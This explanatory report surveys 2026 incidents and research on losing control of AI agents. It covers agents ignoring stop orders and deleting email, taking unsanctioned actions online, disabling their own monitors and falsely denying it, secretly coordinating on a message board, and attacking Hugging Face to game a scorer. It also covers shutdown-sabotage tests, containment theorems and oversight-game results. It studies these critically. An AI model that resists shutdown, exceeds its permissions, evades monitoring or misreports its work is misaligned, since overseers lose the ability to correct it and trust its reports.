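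Fortune (2026) reported that in tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared from such tests once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her prompts contained no such language. If she is right, a conflict between the shutdown and an unfinished task can't easily explain the result. But a scenario that presents the two models as friends may lead Gemini to act like a loyal friend, so the experiment is weak evidence about what agents would do at work.

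### Disobedience outside shutdown tests

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, was managing her email with OpenClaw, agent software that people can run on their own computers. According to Goldman (2026), the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but in her real inbox it deleted messages without asking for confirmation and kept going when she told it to stop. "I had to RUN to my Mac Mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) confirms that she tried to stop it remotely, failed, and had to intervene at the machine.

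According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that context compaction had caused the agent to lose her instruction to seek approval. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses a long history into a summary, and an instruction that the summary omits no longer has any effect. This explains the first deletions, but not why the agent carried on after her stop commands, which were new. She was able to stop it only because she was near the computer.

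Summaries can introduce orders as well as lose them. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One of them, summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), describes an unreleased model that wrote unrelated instructions into 27 of its own summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI disclosed a possibly related case on 18 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that after its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and sent no email, so OpenAI had nothing to stop. The company suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist planted commands, but isn't sure. Of the four causes, a lost order is the closest match for this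 case, though a poor one.

AI systems seem to exceed their permissions more often than they refuse to stop. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Institute found "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American. The Hindustan Times mentions no stop order that the agents ignored. The Institute was running the tests and could presumably have ended them, but that would not have undone what the agents had already done on other people's websites.

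The break-in at Hugging Face in July also began with an evaluation task, and OpenAI says its models were running with reduced safeguards. Another of OpenAI's September reports describes a much more trivial case of overreach. A user asked for a list of large lakes with a citation from the web. The agent worked out the answer with a program, then uploaded its own file to the internet so it would have something to cite.

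Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model overreached in this case too, but OpenAI had complete control of the outcome because it held the weights and could choose not to release them. The AI blogger thezvi describes another case in which OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards.

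The power to stop a system is of little use if people notice a problem too late. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was trying to identify the author of a blog post got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring software flagged this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. In June another agent, looking for figures on public spending on medicines, had entered an Australian health services portal without authorisation. OpenAI could have stopped either agent at once, but it did not find out about the Australian case until 11 August, 54 days later.

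### METR's 44 incidents and the word "rogue"

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

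The 44 cases are not a random sample. METR drew 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models. The remaining two came anonymously from companies. Anthropic's large share may reflect its willingness to publish more than how its models behave. METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents. Any company could also have left the study without explanation before approving the use of its private information.

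METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one that was very hard to shut down, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

Its finding about monitors already looks dated. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two cases from internal coding jobs. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team, which seems to be a misreading of the order. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.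 OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour and hasn't established whether the agents were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring. Both agents weakened oversight, but neither is reported to have refused an order to stop.

Most of the agents in these incidents were still pursuing their assignments, although news reports often call them "rogue", which suggests that they had abandoned those assignments for aims of their own. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* makes this objection about agents that probed US government websites, often while trying to answer ordinary research questions. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that tries another route when the first is blocked is doing what that training rewarded. Stuart Russell says much the same about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI had asked its agents to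 do well in an exam and they went looking for the answers.

The objection is right about most of these cases, and it matters for prevention because a developer can change what training rewards. It is less useful to someone trying to stop an agent. Yue's emails would have disappeared just as fast if the agent had meant to harm her. METR's term "rogue deployment" avoids the problem because it depends on whether people knew and gave permission, not on the agents' goals. "Loss of control" can also be used loosely. California's attorney general, suing OpenAI in November, applied the phrase to 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But at least some of the incidents in this period ended when somebody stopped the run.

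### Whether disobedience rises with capability

Tests give conflicting results on whether more capable models disobey more. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased the preference for avoiding shutdown. These findings came from questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes them and warns that a model's choice to stay on in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation. In Palisade's original test, the three most capable models resisted most. In ShutdownMod, two leading commercial models disobeyed least and the small Qwen model disobeyed most.

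A more capable model will probably misread fewer orders, but it should also be quicker to notice that a shutdown would interfere with its task, as the DeepMind team observed of capable models, and better at finding a way to avoid it. Disobedience could then become rarer, with overreach and avoidance causing a larger share of the remaining cases. The comparisons so far can't test this because they use models from different companies, which differ in training as well as capability.

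Incident counts don't settle the matter either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's summer figure was only slightly above its earlier peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. Nobody can turn such counts into a rate per agent or per order without knowing how many agents were at work or how many orders they received. More agents and more attention from journalists would raise the counts even if every agent behaved as before.

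Models may behave better when they recognise a test. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* summarises OpenAI's view that more capable models do this more often. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. It may therefore behave worse than GPT-6 Astra outside tests, despite the similar scores.

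ShutdownMod offers some reassurance, because the models' obedience doesn't seem to have depended on an obvious test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how much each transcript looked like a test. Even with the stop order included, the SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. In that setting, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, obeyed all 3,000 orders they received. They may still have noticed clues that the judges missed.

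Even a very low rate of disobedience adds up across many agents. If a company sent 10,000 stop orders a day to agents that ignored 0.3% of them, 30 agents a day would carry on working. The consequences would depend on whether those agents obeyed a second order. ShutdownMod didn't measure this, because each test contained only one order, but Yue's agent ignored several.

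## Whether rising capability leads to a point where control fails

A company whose agents ignore 30 stop orders a day can still send somebody to switch those agents off. This works only if people can find the agents and cut them off, and a more capable agent might be better at preventing both. Some writers believe that no safeguard would hold beyond a certain level of capability. Their arguments mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, and they rest on mathematics, the difficulty of understanding such a system, or its speed.

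### A proof about harmful programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could always get this right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "stops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right.

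Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine containing a superintelligence with a checker that inspects any program and its input, and blocks the program if running it would harm people. Their proof that no such checker is possible, which also appears in their 2016 preprint, goes as follows.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
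2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program gets to its harmful step only if T finishes, so it harms people if T halts on I and otherwise does not.
4. A checker that could always tell whether the new program is harmful could therefore always tell whether T halts.
5. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the harm checker cannot exist.

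The proof also works for behaviours other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved the same result for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. As in the proof about harm, it constructs a program that first runs an unknown program and shows the behaviour in question only if the unknown program finishes. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to conclude that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment.

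These theorems rule out a checker that is right about every possible program, but people who want to run one AI system don't need such a checker. They could approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. This rule would never admit a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that some of these rejections are unavoidable. Even an oracle that could tell whether any ordinary program halts could not do the same for machines equipped with that oracle.

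Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification can prove that programs of certain restricted kinds behave correctly, and that railways have used it for train scheduling. Melo and colleagues point out that one can build a whole family of provably aligned systems by combining operations that are each proven to be aligned. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, similarly holds that Alfonseca and colleagues' argument does not preclude practical work on the foundations of safety.

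Alfonseca and colleagues answer that restricted programs would be no use for problems such as epidemics or climate change, where the machine has to take in the state of the world. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't prove this, because how much engineers can verify is a practical question. At present, engineers can't verify much of what matters for control. Developers train language models instead of assembling them from proven parts, so nobody has a proof of safety for any leading model.

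The theorem also applies to very weak programs. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify one. In 2016 the best candidate among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others had not been successfully analyzed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the candidate was the busy beaver. A problem with no general solution can therefore still be solved in a particular case, though this one took decades of work on a machine with only five states.

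Undecidability already applies to programs far simpler than a spam filter, so it can't mark a level of capability at which control fails. Nor does it make control impossible, since it also applied to the computers of the 1940s, and people controlled those.

The proof also concerns prediction rather than control. A timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop a program even if no one could predict what it would do. Melo and colleagues recommend a built-in limit of this sort, so that a model always reaches an end state after a finite number of steps. The program could still do a lot of harm within the hour, and the timer is useless if the program can tamper with it. Whether it can depends on how capable it is and how well people have protected the timer, and computability theory doesn't measure either of these.

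### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, acknowledges in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof holds "only for arbitrary programs". He draws on several other fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it needs no order and takes the passenger wherever it thinks best, perhaps to the gym. As control moves from explicit to delegated, a badly chosen order can do less damage, but the passenger also decides less.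 Yampolskiy thinks that no point on this range gives people both safety and control.

That trade-off is real, and it resembles the one in the off-switch game, where a robot that is confident about what its owner wants stops asking her. But it concerns how much discretion people give a system, and a careless designer could give a weak system a great deal of it.

Yampolskiy also offers a paradox. An AI system ordered to disobey can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This proves that no system can follow every order anyone could phrase, but a person couldn't follow that order either. Nobody's safety depends on following it, and the paradox doesn't show that a system would be unable to obey an order to stop.

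Roman Yampolskiy's most relevant argument for a threshold is that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, because they can't predict, understand or check what the others will do. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He seems right that prediction is difficult, since someone who could predict every move of a chess program would play as well as the program does. But a poor player who can't predict the program's moves can still switch it off during a game it is winning.

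People often control others who understand a matter better than they do. A shop owner who can barely read a balance sheet can dismiss her accountant, because she has the legal right to, can change the locks, and controls the bank account. An accountant who could rewrite the bank's records would be much harder to dismiss. So if a more intelligent system escapes control, it will be because it can defeat the particular means of control people have. Yampolskiy's conclusion is also only about full control. People don't fully control dogs, aircraft or their own children, and how much control is enough depends on what could go wrong.

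### The slow chief executive

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, emphasises speed more. His *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control by five abilities: understanding the system, changing its goals, setting bounds on its behaviour, overriding its decisions and shutting it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not control a superintelligence to this degree.

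Aguirre argues that controlling a faster and more capable system is a contest that people would lose, whatever limits they began with. He also argues that competition between companies pushes people to delegate and to skip precautions. His most distinctive argument applies even if the system is well-meaning. He compares the people overseeing it to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her growing company. When she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass in the company. If she asks for an hour to think, her staff wait 50 hours.

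Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the company then develops well-intentioned ways of working around her, until it has transferred as much authority as it can to people who can act in time. Nobody has refused an order and she still has her title, but most decisions no longer reach her.

In a discussion at the newsletter Understanding AI, one participant objected that self-driving cars already make second-by-second decisions on their own, and that AI might do the same on a battlefield while generals decide which targets to attack. Another participant replied that this assumes AI will never be better than the generals at strategy. The reply is fair, but even an AI that was better at strategy would have the authority to set it only if the generals handed that authority over, or lost it in the way the chief executive does.

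The analogy is a persuasive account of how control can be lost gradually, but it includes no particular speed at which control fails. An executive who ran at half her company's speed would miss a few decisions, and one who ran at a tenth of its speed would miss more. She would also lose the five abilities at different times. She would soon be unable to override individual decisions, because her staff would have acted on them before she heard about them. Her power to close the company might last much longer, provided she noticed a reason to use it.

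An AI system's speed alone would not necessarily defeat a safeguard. A fuse cuts off a current long before an electrician could react, and it works because an overload is easy to detect. Harmful behaviour by a capable agent is much harder to detect. A safeguard fast enough to keep up with the agent would therefore also need good judgement, which in practice probably means using AI to monitor AI.

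Aguirre allows that people might reach a controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding them gradually, though companies would have to reverse almost entirely how they now work. His claim is therefore about the course developers are on. His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), comes closer to naming a threshold. He wrote that existing systems might be very capable, general or autonomous, but did not combine all three qualities at the level of the best humans. He thought this combination would let machines replace people. But each quality can increase gradually, and so can the combination.

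### Oversight as a contest of skill

If weaker AI systems are to watch stronger ones, it matters how quickly the watching gets worse as the difference grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it, and gave the players Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. If the guard's score is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

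$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal players each win half the time. The guard's chance of winning falls to about 24% when the opponent is 200 points ahead, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. It gets steadily worse as the gap widens, but there is no gap at which it suddenly collapses.

A model's skill at guarding may differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues gave each model one score as a guard and another as an opponent. They compared these with its general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at any game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. In noughts and crosses, for example, two superintelligences would always draw. Where skill levels off like this, greater general ability would not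 help an opponent beat a guard that has mastered the game.

The four games in the study were more complicated. The table gives the guard's estimated chance of success when the system it oversees is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Who gained more from general ability | Guard's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | Guards | 13.5% |
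| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | Opponents | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Guards | 9.4% |

The guard does much better in Debate than in the other games, but its success rate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In Wargames, stronger opponents were hardly better at escaping than weaker ones, so the guard's poor chances seem to come from its own weakness. This suggests the result is more a reason to worry about weak monitors than about capable AI. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable opponents were better mainly at writing faults that worked, and were no better at hiding those faults from the guard.

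Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from lines fitted to the results of games between models, rather than observing them directly. The calculation assumes that people use the best possible chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of one stronger still.

Suppose a game favours guards, so that a guard beats an opponent of equal general ability 10 times out of 11, and skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability. The system to be overseen is 800 Elo points ahead of the best trusted model. If the trusted model oversees it in a single step, the chance of success is 9%. Oversight can also pass through intermediate models, each overseeing a stronger one. With two steps of 400 points, each guard has an even chance, and both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps of 200 points,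 each guard has a 76% chance, and all four succeed 33% of the time. Adding more steps lowers the overall chance, to 27% with eight, because every step is another chance to fail. If the game favours the opponent instead, a single step is best.

Even a small failure rate adds up if people have to repeat the exercise. If each round of oversight fails with probability $p$, rounds come at intervals of $\tau$, and a single failure is permanent, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

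$$t_{1/2} = \tau \times \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Even without a dramatic change in the models, a 10% failure rate per yearly round brings the cumulative chance of failure to 50% after about 6.6 years. At a 1% rate, this takes about 69 years.

All these figures come from simplified games. Prompts told the models to role-play deception, and talking a narrator into an escape is much easier than escaping. Engels and colleagues used models that are now well over a year old. They also tested a guard on its own, whereas a real agent that fooled its monitor might still lack the password it needed. The estimates are therefore poor forecasts of how often people would lose control. They do support the idea that the danger depends on the difference in capability between the system and its overseer, so improving the overseer can offset improvements in the system.

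### Capability relative to safeguards

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, generalise this idea from monitors to every kind of safeguard. They define a capability–control gap at time $t$ as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

$C_{\text{AI}}$ is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to assess, limit and interrupt those systems. If $C_{\text{AI}}$ grows faster than $C_{\text{control}}$, the gap between them widens.

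Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that little follows from this. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. A widening gap may be safe for years if the safeguards began with a large margin, and a narrowing gap may still be dangerous if the safeguards were grossly inadequate at the start. They write $G_{\text{crit}}$ for the point at which safeguards become inadequate, but give it no value and deny that the model supplies any universal threshold.

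Elo scores provide a common unit only within one game. A 400-point advantage meant different things in Mafia and Debate, and an operator can't use either figure to determine how likely an agent is to obtain an administrator's password. A single total could also hide a fatal weakness. A company might double the number of people who read its agents' logs while leaving one agent able to delete the logs. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend separate assessments for separate ways of failing.

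In this model, people can bring the threshold closer without changing the AI system. The hospital agent could not have deleted its overseers' accounts if it had only had permission to read them. Safeguards can also become inadequate when a company connects an old AI system to new tools faster than it can test the combination. Postponing the connection would solve that problem, as would a restriction that already covers the new tools.

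Some experimental evidence suggests that capability alone is not enough to predict the risk of losing control. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on three factors: misaligned motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the scores, so a model that scores near zero on one factor gets a low overall score however high the others are. They then tested the models in 400 simulated cases. A model failed only if it achieved a harmful aim and another model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it.

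The total scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed considerably more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evading the monitor. Capability still mattered, however. When they compared Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning made the models more capable and also strengthened their misaligned motives. A developer who adds reasoning to improve a model may therefore raise both factors.

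The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues built the test cases from the same 13 traits that make up the score. Across individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation. The failure rates also depend on the monitor, GPT-4.1, which is older than most of the models it was watching. A better monitor would presumably have caught more of them. In the study, extra monitoring and training aimed at each model's weaknesses reduced failures without making the models less useful.

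### Russell's two transitions

If safeguards can make up for capability, the time people have to build them matters as much as the capability itself. Stuart Russell makes this point in a podcast recorded around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. Gardels quotes him at length in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*.

Russell describes a loss-of-control transition, at which AI systems become capable enough to achieve their objectives regardless of what people want, so that "we no longer have a say in what happens". He adds that it would not be sharp. An earlier transition, which is much harder to notice, comes when the time left before the loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem.

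Suppose the solution needs ten more years of research and the dangerous level of capability is twelve years away, which leaves two years to spare. Then a surge of investment brings the dangerous level forward to eight years away. The solution would now arrive two years too late, so the earlier transition has happened, even though existing systems follow orders as reliably as before. People could still reverse this transition by slowing development for a few years or finding a faster solution, but neither remedy would be available after control was lost.

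According to Russell, most of the people he talks to think the earlier transition has already happened. This is an informal poll, and both dates it compares are guesses. Nobody knows how long a solution would take or whether one exists. Gardels writes that, in Russell's view, AI has now crossed the loss-of-control threshold. But Russell, as quoted, describes that threshold as still to come, and he says that if people learn to build in safety from the start, they might coexist with such systems indefinitely.

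Russell also reports that people at the companies admit they don't know how to solve the problem and are barely working on it, because they have to get the next model out before their competitors do. If so, research on control won't speed up just because capability does.

### Warning levels in company policies and laws

Some companies have tried to specify in advance which capabilities should make them stop or take more care. Self-replication, a system's ability to set up working copies of itself on other computers, was prominent in their early policies. Anthropic's original scaling policy, from 2023, called for stricter safeguards if a model showed an early form of it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from the same year, assigned its highest risk level to a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild.

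Anthropic and OpenAI both later gave self-replication a smaller role in their safety policies. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a checkpoint that called for more testing but did not by itself require stronger protection. In its place, Anthropic introduced an AI research threshold, which a model would cross if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or dramatically speed up progress. In April 2025 OpenAI moved self-replication into a group of research categories that it studies without setting levels that require safeguards. This group also includes undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests, although both bear directly on control. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement among the categories that do have such levels.

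The change is defensible because a model that speeds up AI research brings Russell's loss-of-control transition closer and leaves less time to update every other safeguard, whereas a copy that people can find and delete does limited harm. But the change also means that a model could gain the ability to spread without automatically triggering the companies' strictest procedures. Casper and Mindermann still list autonomous replication among the capabilities to track, along with resistance to shutdown and agents improving the software that runs them.

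In February 2025, Google DeepMind chose a different warning sign: instrumental reasoning, meaning a model's ability to work out that deceiving or evading people would help it reach a goal. A model is at level 1 if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. At level 2, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's written reasoning. Whether a model is at level 1 or level 2 therefore depends partly on how good the monitoring is. If Google DeepMind improved its monitors, a model at level 2 might drop back to level 1 even if its weights stayed the same.

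Legislators have relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above $10^{26}$. The main advantage of these thresholds is that they are easy to check, but they do not account for what a model is given access to, such as a bank account. The EU code of practice lets developers define risk levels in terms of capability, but at least one level must be higher than the model has reached.

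SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hospital that could not stop its agent for two days would have had nothing to report under the first condition if no patient was harmed. The law gives poor early warning because people may lose control some time before anyone is hurt.

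### The Safety Report's judgement and the rest of 2026

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the report also described agents that were carrying out longer series of actions with less oversight but remained unreliable on complex tasks. It warned that tests before release often fail to show how a system will behave in use.

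By October, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and entered an Australian government portal, and two of its coding agents had disabled their own monitors. None of this met the report's strict definition of a loss of control, because the agents either finished what they were doing or ran until somebody stopped them. The judgement therefore still holds as worded, but it did not rule out incidents like these.

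METR's study from February and March found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not one that would be very hard to shut down. This is compatible with the Safety Report, which assessed only whether the most serious outcome was possible yet. METR's study is more useful to an operator because it specifies what agents would still have to learn to do.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviewed existing experiments and graded them by how well they measured what they claimed to measure and whether the results would hold elsewhere. It found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible with current and near-term models, but attributed this to immature tests and warned against concluding that the risk is low. If the tests are that poor, they can't show how much further capability would have to rise before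 control failed, and a company could pass that point without knowing.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the break-in doesn't show whether they would have got through the normal ones. People chose to reduce those safeguards, and they could make a far more lasting choice by releasing the models they already have. Casper and Mindermann point out that control could also be lost if somebody deliberately releases a highly agentic system.

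## Agents that create agents: who can give orders to a group

A stop order is simplest when one person gives it to one agent. But an agent with a large task may start other agents to do parts of it, which researchers call spawning. OpenAI, for example, trains its leading models to launch a few helpers, divide the work among them and exchange information with them through a tool the company provides. The person who set the task may never communicate with the helpers or know how many there are.

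### How an order travels down a chain

Suppose a bookseller asks an agent to cut prices for a sale. The agent starts five helpers, one for each warehouse. Each helper starts five more, one for each type of book, and each of those starts another five to look up titles and change the prices. The bookseller has given instructions to only one of the 156 agents now at work.

She then notices that the discount is 80% instead of 8%, and tells the first agent to stop everything. If each agent passes the order to its own helpers, the order has to cross three links to reach the 125 agents that are changing prices. Suppose each link works 97% of the time. On average, 11 of the 125 will never receive the order and will go on cutting prices, even though no agent has refused an order.

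The order may also change as agents pass it along. One agent might reword "stop everything" as "pause until someone confirms the discount", and a helper that finds last week's email about the sale might take that as confirmation. Or there may be no agent left to pass the order on. If the first agent has finished its part and closed, the bookseller's message doesn't reach the agents at the bottom, and they continue with their assignments.

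The bookseller can bypass the chain by cancelling the account that the agents use to change prices. This stops all of them at once, provided they all use that account. If some helpers have opened their own accounts, she needs a list of those accounts, and the only list may be one that the agents made. She also can't rely on a report that everything has stopped, because it comes through the same chain and may leave out helpers that never replied.

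### One owner, many owners or none

The bookseller at least owns all 156 agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers groups like hers, in which one organisation governs every agent. Such an owner has the authority and usually the means to stop the whole group, and the main difficulty is finding all the agents.

When the agents belong to different owners, nobody has authority over the whole group. Suppose a haulier's agent, a port's agent and an insurer's agent are making new arrangements for a late cargo. The port can switch off its own agent, but the other two may carry on with what that agent has already asked them to do. To stop them, the port would have to persuade the other two companies to intervene, and they might not agree that anything was wrong.

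Someone who owns none of the agents has even less influence. In 2026 agents took over part of DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and used it to exchange messages, including ways to cheat in tests. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that about half of the agents used names suggesting a link to OpenAI. The wiki's moderator noticed the first odd posts on 2 June and spent every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. At one stage he was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. He could not order the agents to stop or be sure of reaching their owner.

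Agents can also outlast their owners. A start-up might go out of business after paying a year in advance for the servers its agent runs on. The agent would keep working, but nobody would read its reports or have the right to give it orders. The company that rents out the servers could still switch it off, but would have little reason to look at it unless somebody complained.

### The message board at OpenAI

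In the largest known case of agents acting as a group, all the agents had the same owner. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face together, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. OpenAI described what happened in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an AI safety group, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another.

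The agents began cooperating in May, during training. One agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents for the file. It left the note in a service they all used to install software. Other agents found it and began leaving their own notes, and the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed them to use. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around that time, but the leaders who later had to deal with the consequences did not learn of its significance at the time.

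On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

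By the end of the next day, the agents had a new board. The wipe had erased the old messages but had not changed the model that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI had trained this unreleased research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and part of that training took place during the weeks when the first board was in use. OpenAI later found that sharing data through improvised channels had become more common over one of the model's training runs. Anyone trying to stop such a group therefore has to deal with the agents' learned behavior as well as their messages.

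OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. One of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on the board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause of this messaging. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

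### The attack and how it ended

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found the answer. Hundreds of them looked for a way to deceive this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, however, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

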